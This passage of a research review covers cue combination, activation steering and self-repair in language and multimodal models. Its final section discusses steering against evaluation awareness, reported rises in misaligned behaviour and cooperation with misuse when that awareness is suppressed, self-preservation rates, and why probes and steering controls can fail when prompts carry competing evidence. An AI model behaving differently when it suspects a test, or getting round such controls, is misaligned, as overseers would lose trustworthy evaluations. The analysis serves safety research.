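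Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, avoided this randomness by always taking each model's most likely output. Six models estimated the position of a marker on a ruled line from 0 to 1. The image showed the marker as a blob with one of six levels of blur, and a sentence gave its position either exactly or as a range up to 0.5 wide. On conflict trials, the positions given by the image and the sentence differed by 0.05 or 0.10.

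Xie and Alanwar used each model's errors with one source to compute the ideal weight for the image in all 36 conditions, then compared it with the weight implied by the model's answers. A slope of 1 between the two means the actual weight changes as much as the ideal weight does, and a slope of 0 means the actual weight doesn't change with reliability.

| Model | Slope, if the sentence is treated as Gaussian | Slope, if the sentence is treated as a range |
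|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Idefics3-8B | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 0.23 | 0.11 |

The second column is the fairer test. "Between 0.4 and 0.6" excludes values outside the range but doesn't favour the middle. A model given a sharp marker at 0.45 should stay close to 0.45, whereas the Gaussian formula pulls the estimate towards 0.5.

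All six models adjusted their cue weights in the right direction, but none by the full amount. Between 39% and 78% of answers repeated the midpoint of the stated range. An image weight of 0.3 therefore often meant that the model copied the text on most trials and used the image on the others, a kind of switching that Ernst and Banks ruled out in people.

A model that copies the number from one source may still be adding evidence from both. If it always outputs its most likely number, its answer will switch abruptly from the sentence's value to the image's value as the log-odds between them pass zero. Xie and Alanwar recorded only the numbers the model output, so we can't tell from their results whether it adds the evidence smoothly and then picks one number, or uses only one source at a time.

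The weights were further from ideal in extreme cases. Without the ruler, the position was hard to read from the image, and five models gave the image an average weight of 0.00 to 0.07 where the ideal was 0.02 to 0.20. When the image was sharp and the sentence stated the value exactly, Qwen3-VL-32B still gave the image a weight of 0.70.

In a second experiment, the competing source was the model's memory. Xie and Alanwar recoloured objects in photographs, such as a banana turned purple, and asked models for the colour of either "the banana" or "the object". Naming the banana made models 4 to 9 percentage points less likely to report the visible colour. As the researchers drained colour from the photograph, the influence of memory relative to the visible evidence grew in five of the six models, from 6–12% to 10–36%. Reliability weighting predicts such an increase. The researchers also tried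 to predict the size of the effect from each model's separate answers, but the prediction failed a calibration check.

### Cues that training made unnecessary

A clear, informative cue can also have no influence. Xie and Alanwar tested two robot-control models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In one set of tasks, the same scene allowed ten goals, so only the instruction identified the task. In another, the layout of the objects also identified the task. The researchers then replaced the instruction with another that was valid in the same scene.

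OpenVLA-OFT followed the new instruction in 97% of trials in the first set and at most 1% in the second. The instruction was equally clear in both sets, so its reliability cannot explain the difference. During training on the second set, the instruction gave no information beyond the layout, and the model had apparently learned to ignore it. The other model, π0.5, followed the new instruction in 97% of trials in the first set and 28% in the second. In 42% of trials in the second set, it completed neither the old task nor the new one.

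A model may not learn a cue even when it is informative. Xie and Alanwar added a coloured square identifying the task to every frame of the first set, then retrained an OpenVLA model on it. The model still followed conflicting instructions 92% of the time, compared with 93% for a version trained without the square. It could already read instructions, which were enough to solve the tasks.

Training may similarly lead a network to use some internal copies of a cue more than others. If one copy was sufficient throughout training, there was little pressure on later layers to learn to read another, even an accurate one. A copy that later layers don't read would not restore the answer after steering. Researchers therefore need to measure how much each copy affects the answer, as well as how reliable it is.

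Developers have since replaced many of the models in these experiments, including all the closed models in BayesBench (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite), as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4, which Lee and colleagues tested. Qwen3-VL and Qwen3.5 have succeeded Qwen2.5-VL. The results of Shao and colleagues suggest that newer models may combine evidence better. The additive rule does not seem confined to the smallest models, since Barua and colleagues found R² values of 0.76 to 0.87 in three larger ones, with 7 to 12 billion parameters.

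### Steering while the sources conflict

A few experiments have steered models while two sources disagreed. *Pixels Versus Priors* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) used pictures of objects in unusual colors, such as a blue strawberry. Answering "What color is this strawberry?" requires the picture, while answering "What color are most strawberries?" requires memory. The researchers kept the picture fixed, measured how the final token's activation differed between the two questions, and averaged the differences. Adding the resulting vector at several layers steered the model towards the picture, and subtracting it steered the model towards memory. They steered only on questions the model had answered wrongly.

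| Model | Colour, towards picture | Colour, towards memory | Size, towards picture | Size, towards memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next | 90% | 57% | 67% | 28% |
| Qwen2-VL | 94% | 57% | 86% | 52% |
| Janus-Pro | 94% | 46% | 71% | 45% |

The percentages are the share of answers that flipped. Steering towards memory flipped a smaller share every time, although it covered at least as many layers. The edit leaves the picture in the prompt, where later layers can read it again, and this seems to have weakened the steering. But the two directions involved different questions, which may have started with different margins between the competing answers.

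In *Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multi-modal LLMs*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) built 2,000 examples in which a passage and an image conflict. They computed a steering vector from the difference between the model's activations when told to answer from the text and when told to answer from the image. They then scaled the vector to the activations' average length, which makes the steering very strong.

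Steering raised the share of answers that followed the passage from 35% to 64% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and the share that followed the image from 15% to 48% in Qwen2-VL-7B. Across the four models tested, 36% to 57% of answers still did not follow the chosen source. Stronger steering made the output repetitive, and much weaker steering had no noticeable effect.

In both studies, steering also increased attention to the favoured source. It may therefore have changed the weight of that source instead of adding evidence of its own. The rule for text and images can express both possibilities:

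- added evidence: s = β_T·e_T + β_V·e_V + prior + a·m
- changed weights: s = (β_T + b·m)·e_T + (β_V + c·m)·e_V + prior

Here m is the dose, and a, b and c are constants. In the RealworldQA example, raising the image's weight by 0.5 would move the log-odds by 0.83 towards the image's answer, but would have no effect once blur had removed the image evidence. Adding evidence of 0.83 would have the same effect at every level of blur. Steering the models across the grid of Barua and colleagues would show whether steering changes the weight or adds evidence, but neither steering study varied the clarity of its sources.

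How researchers compute the vector probably matters. Both vectors came from changing the question or instruction but not the picture, so they may carry information about which source to use. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) instead takes the difference between activations for altered and normal pictures, such as blue and yellow bananas. That vector should carry information about the picture's content, so it is more likely to act as added evidence.

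*Beyond Modality Preference* (2026) steers models towards either the image or the text. Stronger steering shifted more predictions at first, but the effect levelled off at moderate strengths. This plateau could occur if steering changes how much weight the model gives each source, and the favoured source already decided nearly every answer it could. It could also occur if steering adds evidence and few answers remained to flip. Measuring log-odds would help to separate these explanations.

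### Does an edited activation have a reliability?

Unlike blur, steering acts partway through the model's processing, and its effect depends on what the edited activation stores.

One possibility is that the activation stores a reading, the model stores that reading's reliability elsewhere, and a later layer combines the two. Steering would then change the reading but not its stored reliability, so steering by the same amount would have less effect on a garbled passage than on a clear one.

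Earlier layers may instead have already weighted the cue by its reliability, so that the activation stores the resulting evidence. Steering by the same amount would then add the same log-odds whether the passage was clear or garbled. The model would still weight its inputs by reliability, but the edit would bypass that weighting.

Both arrangements would produce the results of Barua and colleagues, because both give the same output when nobody edits the activations. Studies that only vary inputs and read outputs therefore cannot show whether later layers treat an edited activation as a cue with its own reliability. All 2,765 questions also put sources in conflict, so the results do not show whether the model adds up two agreeing sources in the same way or discounts their overlap.

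### An experiment that would decide it

A decisive experiment would vary the steering strength, the number of agreeing cues, their clarity and the number of places steered. It could use yes-or-no questions about invented facts, which the model could not answer from memory. The prompt would state each fact in one, two, four or eight independent reports. The experimenter would make reports less clear by garbling some of their words, and would steer at the end of one, two, four or eight reports.

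There are ten pairings of the number of reports and the number of edits, excluding those with more edits than reports. Six of them leave some reports unedited. Clarity has three levels, set separately for edited and unedited reports, and there are seven doses, so the grid has 462 conditions.

The experimenter would record the log-odds at the first token of the answer, measure each report alone, and fit the weights only on conditions with a single report or a single edit. The remaining conditions would test the predictions. Editing one report can also change the activations at later ones, so the experimenter should vary which reports receive the edit and check how far the activations at the others change.

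Two numbers summarise each condition. The slope is the change in log-odds per unit of dose, and the threshold is the dose that flips the answer.

| View | Slope with one report edited | Slope with more reports edited | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering adds fixed evidence | The same for any number or clarity of reports | Grows in proportion to the number edited | Grows in proportion to the margin |
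| Steering moves a cue that the model weights by reliability | Rises with the clarity of the edited report | Equals the sum of the separate slopes | Lower when the edited reports are the clear ones |
| Untouched copies restore the answer | Shrinks as unedited reports are added | Exceeds the sum of the separate slopes | May not exist until the edit covers nearly every copy |
| The direction is at fault | Small or reversed, even with only one report | Stays small or erratic | Often none at coherent doses, until the direction changes |
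| The model corrects the disturbance | Falls as the dose grows, even with no unedited report | Falls as the total disturbance grows | Higher than small doses suggest, or absent |

The first two rows are versions of the first view, and the second row draws on perception research. To see how they differ, suppose four clear reports each add 2 to the log-odds, and a dose of 1 at one report removes 1. Flipping the answer takes a dose of 8 at one report or 2 at each of the four. Now suppose one report becomes half as reliable, so the total falls to 7. If steering adds fixed evidence, a dose of 7 at any report flips the answer. If the model weights the edited reading by its reliability, a dose of 7 is enough at a clear report, but the unclear one needs 14.

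The slope could also be lower for unclear reports because the direction fits garbled text badly. The experimenter should therefore recompute the direction at each level of clarity and use the same absolute dose throughout.

If the model restores the original answer from unedited reports, those reports lower the slope, which they don't do in either version. If any one copy is enough to restore the answer, editing three of the four reports has almost no effect, and editing all four produces the full effect. If the model discounts outliers, the slope would also depend on the unedited reports, but it would recover if the experimenter reworded those reports to support the steered answer.

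To test the fourth view, the experimenter needs to add a random vector alongside the steering vector in one more condition. If the model responds to disturbance itself, the random vector should reduce the slope even at doses that don't harm performance on unrelated tasks.

The experiment would not need unusual resources. Barua and colleagues ran their whole study on one machine with eight GPUs and trained no language models. A grid of this size needs only short prompts and one output token per prompt.

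## Is compensation after ablation a change of weights?

An observer who loses one cue relies more on the others. In the weighted average, deleting one of four equal cues raises each remaining weight from 1/4 to 1/3. Language models seem to behave similarly after an ablation, because later components often compensate for part of the lost effect. Fixed connections can produce the same measurements, though this self-repair would be strong evidence for cue combination if it meant that the model recomputes its cue weights after damage.

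Cue combination does not always predict compensation. In a choice between two answers, when one of several independent cues disappears, the others keep their weights. But if two cues are identical copies, an ideal observer who splits the weight between them should give one the full weight when the other is missing. Complete self-repair would be consistent with an observer who had a duplicate and knew that the original was gone.

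### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The first clear case of compensation came from GPT-2 Small, on the task of completing "John gave a drink to" with the name of the other person in the sentence. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that the model gets about 80% of these right. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads in seven classes. "Name movers" copy the right name to the output, and "negative name movers" lower its score. When they replaced the name movers' output with an average, "backup" heads began to supply the name, and the negative name movers lowered its score less. They suspected that the model had learned this from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network.

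McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output at the final token with that layer's output on other prompts. In one example, when they removed the attention output of layer 18, layer 20 contributed more to the answer. Late MLPs normally lower the score of the model's top answer, and they lowered it less after ablation.

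To measure compensation, we need to distinguish a component's direct effect from its total effect. The direct effect is how much the component's own output changes a token's score while every other component's output stays fixed. The total effect also includes the responses of later components. In Chinchilla's middle layers, those responses restored about 70% of the score lost by ablating a layer, so a layer with a direct effect of 1 would have a total effect of about 0.3.

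An ablation can have a small total effect without self-repair, which requires a later component to change its contribution. McGrath and colleagues cite earlier work on image networks that, like Chinchilla, add each layer's output to a running sum. Whole layers could be removed from those networks with little effect because many of the layers did not depend on one another. In Chinchilla, too, removing one attention layer barely changed most later attention layers.

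The compensation was roughly proportional to the loss. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit explained 92% of the variance. McGrath and colleagues describe two possible mechanisms. In one, a later component always subtracts part of the earlier signal, so it subtracts less when that signal disappears. In the other, a backup stays inactive until the signal goes missing and then supplies it. A backup that replaced a fixed share of whatever was missing would also give a straight line across prompts, so we can't tell from this result which mechanism the model uses.

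### Partial, noisy and partly due to normalisation

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single heads instead of whole layers and used ordinary training text instead of a narrow task. They define self-repair as the change in the right token's score minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

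Rushing and Nanda found self-repair after ablating many individual heads in the later layers of several models, but it was usually incomplete. For the same head, the amount of self-repair varied widely from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the head's lost contribution, so the model did better without the head. They concluded that a single mechanism was unlikely to explain self-repair.

One cause was normalisation, which rescales the final activation before the model converts it into scores. It divides the activation by a number proportional to the activation's length. Suppose a head writes (3, 0) and all the other components together write (3, 8). The sum is (6, 8), with length 10. If the answer's score is the first number divided by the length, it is 0.6, with 0.3 from the head and 0.3 from the rest.

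Without the head, the activation is (3, 8), its length is 8.54, and the score is 3/8.54 = 0.35. The other components now contribute 0.35 instead of 0.30, although their output has not changed. The score has fallen by 0.25 instead of 0.30, so an experimenter would record self-repair of 0.05.

Rushing and Nanda derive the general formula for a head with no later components to respond:

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

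where S and S′ are the scaling factors before and after the ablation. Even a ratio of 1.02 matters when scores are large. A token with a score of 10 gains 0.2 from the first term, which offsets a fifth of the loss from a head with a direct effect of 1.

For one head in Pythia-160M, the ratio was above 1 on 91% of tokens when Rushing and Nanda replaced the head's output with its output on other text, and on every token when they set its output to zero. Across models, normalisation made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. This figure is rough because it covers only the 2% of tokens where each head had the largest direct effect, and because they limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100, as the raw values were too extreme to average.

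Like the weighted average, normalisation multiplies every remaining contribution by the same factor when one is removed. But in normalisation that factor depends on the length of the activation, not on the reliability of any cue. Removing a component that carries no information about the answer could therefore strengthen all the others.

Small sets of MLP neurons were another cause of the compensation. In Llama-7B, the single most helpful neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. For the most closely studied head, which was in Pythia-160M, these neurons had usually opposed the right token before the ablation and opposed it less afterwards. The neurons differed between prompts, and none was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of tokens.

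### Varying the signal instead of deleting it

Deleting a component tests only one level of its signal, so it cannot distinguish a later component that always opposes the signal from one that switches on when the signal is lost. Suppose a component sends a signal of 10, and deleting it raises a later component's contribution by 7. The table shows how much that contribution would rise under each explanation.

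| Signal from the earlier component | Rise if the later component subtracts 70% of the signal | Rise if the later component switches on below 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (intact) | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 0 (deleted) | 7 | 7 |

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) ran this kind of test in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, using four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models judged whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false counterpart that differed only in the fact it asserted. For each model, they kept the 478 to 598 pairs in which it judged both statements correctly. They measured the gap between the model's average scores for the right and wrong answers, which is close to the log-odds.

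In each model, Ahmad and colleagues identified a core of one or two MLP neurons that supported the right verdict on both true and false statements. They replaced the core's activation on each statement with its activation on the partner statement, which removed 53% to 57% of the gap. They conclude that the core carries more than half of the effect.

That conclusion needs qualifying because the swap reverses the core's evidence instead of removing it, which doubles the loss. Reversing one of the four equal cues in the earlier example also halved the total. If the gap changes linearly between the two settings, the core supplies only 26% to 28% of it.

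To test settings in between, Ahmad and colleagues set the core's activation to

a(λ) = m − (λ/2)·Δ

where m is the midpoint of the core's activations on the two statements, and Δ is its activation on the partner minus its activation on the statement itself. The dose λ measures how much of the original signal remains. It is +1 in the unedited model, 0 at the neutral midpoint and −1 after a full swap. Doses below −1 push the core further than the partner statement does.

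Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. On the true statement, m = 3 and Δ = −4, so a(λ) = 3 + 2λ. Setting the neuron to zero, a common form of ablation, gives a dose of λ = −1.5, so an experimenter who meant to delete the neuron's evidence would have pushed its activation below its value on the false statement.

Replacing the activation with an average over many statements works better on the whole, but not for every pair. If the average is 3 and another pair has activations of 3.5 and 3.3, the dose is −4. In the experiment, this method produced doses with magnitudes up to 5.1. Using the activation from a random statement in the same task gives a dose near +1 or −1, depending on whether that statement is true or false. Some of the noise in earlier self-repair studies may therefore come from doses that varied without the experimenters'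 knowledge.

### Counterweights and the dose law

Ahmad and colleagues next measured how later parts of the model respond to the dose. They chose candidates from the model's weights alone, looking for neurons and other directions that raise or lower the scores of words about truth and falsity. They replaced each candidate's activation with its value on the partner statement and recorded how much of the gap disappeared. This contribution, E, is positive if the candidate supports the right verdict and negative if it opposes it. Their law is

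E = own + γ·λ

Here "own" is what the candidate contributes when the core is neutral, and γ is the strength and sign of the core's influence through the candidate. Ahmad and colleagues call a candidate with a negative γ a counterweight and one with a positive γ a relay.

They fitted the law at doses of +1, 0 and −1, using the same slope for true and false statements but separate values of "own". They then predicted the results at +½ and −½.

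| Model | Core neurons | Candidates after the core | With a reliable slope | Counterweights | Relays | R² at the new doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1 | 20 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 22 | 17 | 14 | 3 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 16 | 14 | 9 | 5 | 0.90 |
| Mistral-7B | 2 | 23 | 19 | 11 | 8 | 0.65 |

Of the 81 candidates, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, which shows that the core influences them, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. A curve through the same three doses predicted the new results better than the line did, with about a sixth of the squared error, but the curvature was small and adding it barely changed the slopes. The results are strong evidence against a sharp switch, but they do not show that the response is exactly linear.

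A neuron in layer 31 of Mistral shows how a fixed slope can look like repair. Its output promotes the word "false", and its fitted values are own = −0.393 and γ = −0.398.

| Dose on the core | Neuron's contribution under the law | Change from the unedited model |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | −0.79 | 0 |
| +½ | −0.59 | +0.20 |
| 0 | −0.39 | +0.40 |
| −½ | −0.19 | +0.60 |
| −1 | +0.01 | +0.80 |

γ is −0.398 in every row, so the neuron always pushes against the core. It pushes less when the core's signal weakens, and pushes the other way when the signal reverses. The measured contributions were close to these predictions, at about −0.76 in the unedited model and +0.04 after the swap. An experimenter who compared only the first and third rows would see the neuron's contribution rise by 0.40 after the core lost its signal, and might call this repair. Someone who compared the first and last rows might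 think the model had started using the neuron to preserve the verdict.

Counterweights differ greatly in importance. After the core swap in Gemma, also swapping the strongest counterweight's activation removed 31% of the remaining gap on true statements. The equivalent swap in Llama removed less than 2%.

Normalisation explains little of this. Multiplying every contribution by the same positive number cannot turn an opposing contribution into a supporting one, yet many counterweights made that switch at larger doses. Ahmad and colleagues calculated that normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the change in the strongest examples from three of the models. The 30% that Rushing and Nanda reported is compatible with this, because removing a component usually shortens the activation, while swapping in another value need not.

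Two further results suggest that the opposition exists before any ablation. The same counterweights appeared in the base models, before instruction tuning. The size of γ also correlated with how closely a candidate's input weights aligned with the core's output (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82). But this alignment predicted a candidate's contribution in the unedited model about equally well, and it did not predict the sign of γ.

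Neighbouring layers also partly cancel each other in many intact models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens. It found this cancellation in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If both layers add vectors of the same length, the second removes about 20% of what the first added. The cancellation emerged during pretraining and was roughly proportional to the earlier layer's contribution. GPT-2 and Phi models did not show it, so it cannot explain the backup heads in GPT-2 Small.

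### The backup heads revisited

Ahmad and colleagues also returned to GPT-2 Small, where they had not chosen the components themselves. They swapped the output of two name movers in 300 pairs of prompts and measured ten heads in later layers. The seven heads that followed the law were all counterweights, and five of them were backup heads. One negative name mover had a slope of −0.89, seven times as steep as the next steepest. A weaker push from this head against the right name may partly explain why the model's preference for that name barely changed when Bayat Makou and colleagues ablated the three main name movers.

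Another negative name mover at first seemed to violate the law because its contribution fell and then rose as the dose changed. This name mover receives much of the core's signal through the head with the steepest slope. When the experimenters edited that head together with the core, the response became nearly linear, and R² rose from 0.41 to 0.97. A nonlinear response can therefore come from an intermediate component rather than a switch.

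Rushing and Nanda discuss another explanation for backup heads. These heads sometimes move names on ordinary text, and they also do so when given the input that the name movers normally read. The model may carry a signal that a task still needs doing, which the first capable head acts on and then clears. If that head is missing, the signal remains and a later head responds to it. This would also require no change to the model's parameters.

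In attention heads, the difference between fixed connections and changing weights is less clear than in neurons. A head's parameters are fixed, but it computes how much attention to give each token afresh for every input. Across the ten GPT-2 heads, the strength of the slope correlated with the weights that determine where a head attends (rank correlation 0.82), but not with the weights that determine what it copies. If ablating the name movers makes a backup head attend more to the correct name, the head does give that name more weight, but it would do so through a fixed rule, without estimating reliability.

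### Fixed gains fit a sum

For the true-or-false task, the evidence favours a linear sum with fixed weights over weights that the model recomputes after ablation. The core affects the answer through several routes, some with positive weights and some with negative ones. If the direct route has a weight of 1 and the other routes' weights add up to −0.7, the core's total weight is 0.3. Removing the core therefore lowers the output by 0.3 per unit of signal, and the apparent repair of 0.7 is the difference between the direct and total effects.

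After ablation, the counterweights opposed the verdict less, and in many cases eventually supported it. An observer who responded to the loss by relying more on every remaining cue would not produce this pattern. A larger weight strengthens a contribution without changing its sign, so supporting components would support the verdict more and opposing ones would oppose it more.

The effects of the two edits add only approximately. In Mistral, editing both core neurons by a small amount moved the counterweights more than the sum of the two separate edits. In Gemma, the joint change after a full swap was slightly less than the sum, at 0.43 compared with 0.47 (0.34 plus 0.13). Ahmad and colleagues also did not determine whether a counterweight's own activation changes or later components use it differently. If later components use it differently, reweighting could still account for some of the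 compensation.

None of these experiments varied the reliability of a cue. Fixed gains are equally compatible with an observer whose weights reflect reliabilities learned in training and with a network whose weights are arbitrary. To test for reliability weighting, an experimenter would have to make the core's signal noisier and check whether the influence of the core and its counterweights changed as predicted.

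Counterweights resemble the negative weights that an ideal observer gives to some cues with correlated errors, but reading them this way is an interpretation. They might instead keep the model from becoming overconfident or stop it repeating a word. If correlated errors explain the counterweights, γ should depend on how strongly the core's errors correlate with those of the model's other sources. This is testable, but Ahmad and colleagues did not measure these errors.

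The dose law is also narrow in scope. Apart from the test on GPT-2, it comes from one true-or-false task, measured at a single token. The ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays applies only to candidates that Ahmad and colleagues selected for their link to words about truth. Beyond a dose of −1, most responses level off and the line no longer predicts them. A component that is inactive in the intact model and switches on only after damage would also violate the law, and Ahmad and colleagues say their results do not rule one out.

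### From ablation to added vectors

Self-repair after ablation suggests that the direct effect of a steering edit can overstate its total effect. If counterweights cancel 40% of a signal, they should also cancel 40% of whatever steering adds to it. The remaining 60% would still reach the answer, so this kind of compensation weakens steering without restoring the original behaviour. To offset it, the experimenter would need a dose about 1.7 times as large (1/0.6).

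This reasoning treats steering as a change in the dose on the core. In the example with activations of 5 and 1, adding −4 gives 1 and −3. The dose falls from +1 to −1 on the true statement and rises from +1 to +3 on the false one. A counterweight moves against the change by the same amount in both cases. Setting both activations to −1 would instead erase the difference between the statements. Ahmad and colleagues group fixed-strength steering with this second kind of edit, which is right only when steering sets an activation to a fixed value, not when it adds a vector.

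The larger doses in their experiment are closer to steering. In all four models, the average verdict had not reversed at a dose of −1 but had by −3, so the counterweights did not prevent the core from controlling the answer. On true statements in Gemma, each further step of two dose units lowered the gap by less: 2.85, 2.38, 1.09 and then 0.54. Llama showed no such decline, and each step lowered the gap by 2.07 to 2.70. Growing compensation could explain Gemma's pattern, but so could saturation of the core's own effect.

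In one test, they did add a vector, a perturbation trained to flip the verdict, to the outputs of the attention heads and MLPs in every layer at the final token. At the strength they used, only in Qwen did it reverse the average verdict on both true and false statements. Across the four models, 24 candidates that had been neutral or opposed to the right verdict came to support it. In Mistral, the gap on true statements fell only from 4.60 to 4.23, while one neuron's contribution rose from −1.93 to +1.05. This is the best evidence here that components which compensate for a swap also resist an added vector. However, the perturbation acted at every layer, so it could have altered these candidates directly, and testing one strength cannot show whether their slopes stayed the same.

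Patrawala and colleagues suggest that correction between layers helps explain why steering often needs very large doses, but the average correction seems too small for that. If the next layer cancelled 20% of a vector, the dose would only have to be 1.25 times as large to make up for it. At 40%, their most extreme average, it would have to be about 1.7 times as large. They also found some directions along which the next layer cancels nearly everything the previous one wrote. Correction might remove almost all the effect of a steering vector along those directions, but it would leave a vector along other directions largely intact.

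A backup that responds to a missing signal might not respond to steering, because adding a vector towards a wrong answer leaves the original signal in place. Evidence of such a backup after ablation would therefore not show that the model can recover from steering.

Counterweights could also reverse the effect of steering. A counterweight that promotes the word "true" is more active when the core signals "false". A "false" direction computed from average activations would include this activity, so steering along it would raise the score for "true". Ahmad and colleagues raise a similar possibility for directions found with probes, but have not tested it.

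## What this means for safety controls that act on representations

Developers have tried to steer models away from treating a scenario as a test, towards refusing harmful requests, and away from harmful traits such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). In each case, the prompt can contain evidence that the steering does not affect.

| Aim of the edit | Competing evidence that stays in the prompt |
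|---|---|
| Suppress test awareness | Anything that looks like a test, such as an invented company or a suspiciously convenient chance to misbehave |
| Strengthen refusal | An innocent-sounding reason for the request, a role for the model to play, or an instruction to comply |
| Reduce a harmful trait | A system prompt that asks for the trait, earlier replies that display it, or pressure from the user |

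On the additive view, an edit fails where this evidence is strongest. That is a serious weakness in a safety control, because the people trying to defeat it write the prompts and can make the evidence stronger.

### Steering against test awareness

A safety test is informative only if the model behaves as it would in ordinary use. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, mention an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model said so often that it was being tested. Testers may be able to get round this problem by using steering to suppress the model's representation of being tested, then checking whether its behaviour gets worse. Heidari and colleagues credit Hua and colleagues (2025) with showing that such edits can make a model act more as it would in deployment.

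The additive view predicts that steering will help least in contrived scenarios, where it is needed most. Suppose the log-odds in favour of "this is a test" are 2 in a realistic scenario (a probability of 88%) and 7 in a contrived one (99.9%). An edit that subtracts 4 from the log-odds lowers the probability to 12% in the realistic scenario but only to 95% in the contrived one.

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's testing, describes such an experiment. The researchers computed four vectors from contrasting prompts. One came from prompts that described the model either as being tested through a simulated conversation or as simply having a conversation. Another came from prompts that presented a scenario as either fictional or real. Control vectors came from unrelated contrasts, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. The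 researchers computed the vectors at every layer and subtracted them at a tenth of the average activation length in the middle layer, which was roughly the highest strength that kept strange outputs negligible.

They then ran automated audits, in which another model holds conversations with Claude and scores its behaviour. The testing-versus-conversation vector had by far the largest effect. Claude less often mentioned being tested, and its misaligned behaviour rose moderately, to a rate higher than in the unsteered Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 but lower than in Sonnet 4.5. Cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts rose most. In separate tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for crimes, misaligned behaviour stayed near zero whichever vector the researchers used.

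Anthropic also checked how much test awareness remained after steering in the blackmail scenario, which it chose partly because it is contrived. For each transcript, the researchers took the activations at 50 random tokens and had an "activation oracle" describe them in words. They counted the model as aware of the test if any description suggested it. Steering nearly eliminated explicit mentions of testing. It also substantially reduced the rate of awareness measured with the oracle, but that rate remained fairly high.

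Untouched evidence in the prompt could explain what remained. But the measure is so lenient that if the oracle wrongly mentioned a test on 2% of tokens, with independent errors, it would flag 64% of transcripts in which the model represented no test. The model may also need a stronger signal to mention a test than the oracle needs to detect one. A single shift in log-odds could then remove nearly all of the model's mentions and still leave a signal the oracle can detect.

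In April 2026, Anthropic reported a similar experiment on an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The new vectors represented recognising a test, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. Subtracting any of them reduced mentions of testing and moderately increased misaligned behaviour, though the rate stayed below those of unsteered Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Cooperation with misuse again rose the most. Deception scores rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10.

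The rise in cooperation with misuse is hard to interpret. Claude may be more willing to help with misuse in real use than in tests. Anthropic also suggests that suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case the suspicion would make it less likely to help with misuse in real use too. The vectors may also overlap with refusal directions, so that subtracting them weakens refusal directly. The random vectors cannot rule this out, because they have no safety-related content. Researchers could check for this overlap by steering on harmful requests that the model does not represent as tests, where a vector that works only by suppressing test awareness should have little effect.

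*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) shows why it helps to steer in both directions. The unsteered Qwen3-30B-Thinking had a self-preservation rate of 33.2%, and steering in either direction lowered it, to 22.4% and 27.0%. If awareness of the test were holding the rate down, suppressing that awareness should have raised it. The drops look more like a general effect of disturbing the model, or like noise, since the model's results varied a great deal.

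In June 2026, Anthropic reported that the internal representations of Claude Sonnet 5 also appeared largely able to distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. In its card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic described significant rates of test awareness that the model did not always put into words.

### Why reading and changing come apart

Developers can also monitor a model by training a probe to read a representation, but an accurate probe does not guarantee that editing the representation will change the model's answer. If a model holds four near-identical copies of a verdict, a probe on any one copy would predict the answer almost perfectly, but reversing that copy would rarely change the answer.

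Heidari and colleagues found the opposite mismatch, a direction that barely predicted a behaviour but could change it. They studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They derived the direction from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the wording suggested ordinary use or an evaluation. They measured it by AUROC, the probability that it scores a random evaluation prompt higher than a random ordinary one. The AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer of every model. At some other layers it fell below 0.5, which is chance, especially in the Olmo models, so the same direction would have misled a monitor there.

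Another language model then judged 3,000 answers per model for signs of test awareness, on a scale from 0 to 3. At least 93.9% of each model's answers scored 0. The probe's readings hardly predicted these scores. The rank correlation stayed below 0.19 at every layer, and in four of the six models its peak was no better than that of random directions.

This is weaker evidence of a mismatch than it seems, because so few answers scored above 0. The highest share was 6.1%, in Olmo3-32B. If each answer counts separately, even a probe that ranked all of those answers above all the others would reach a correlation of only about 0.41. For Nemotron3-49B, where the share was 0.17%, the maximum correlation would be about 0.07.

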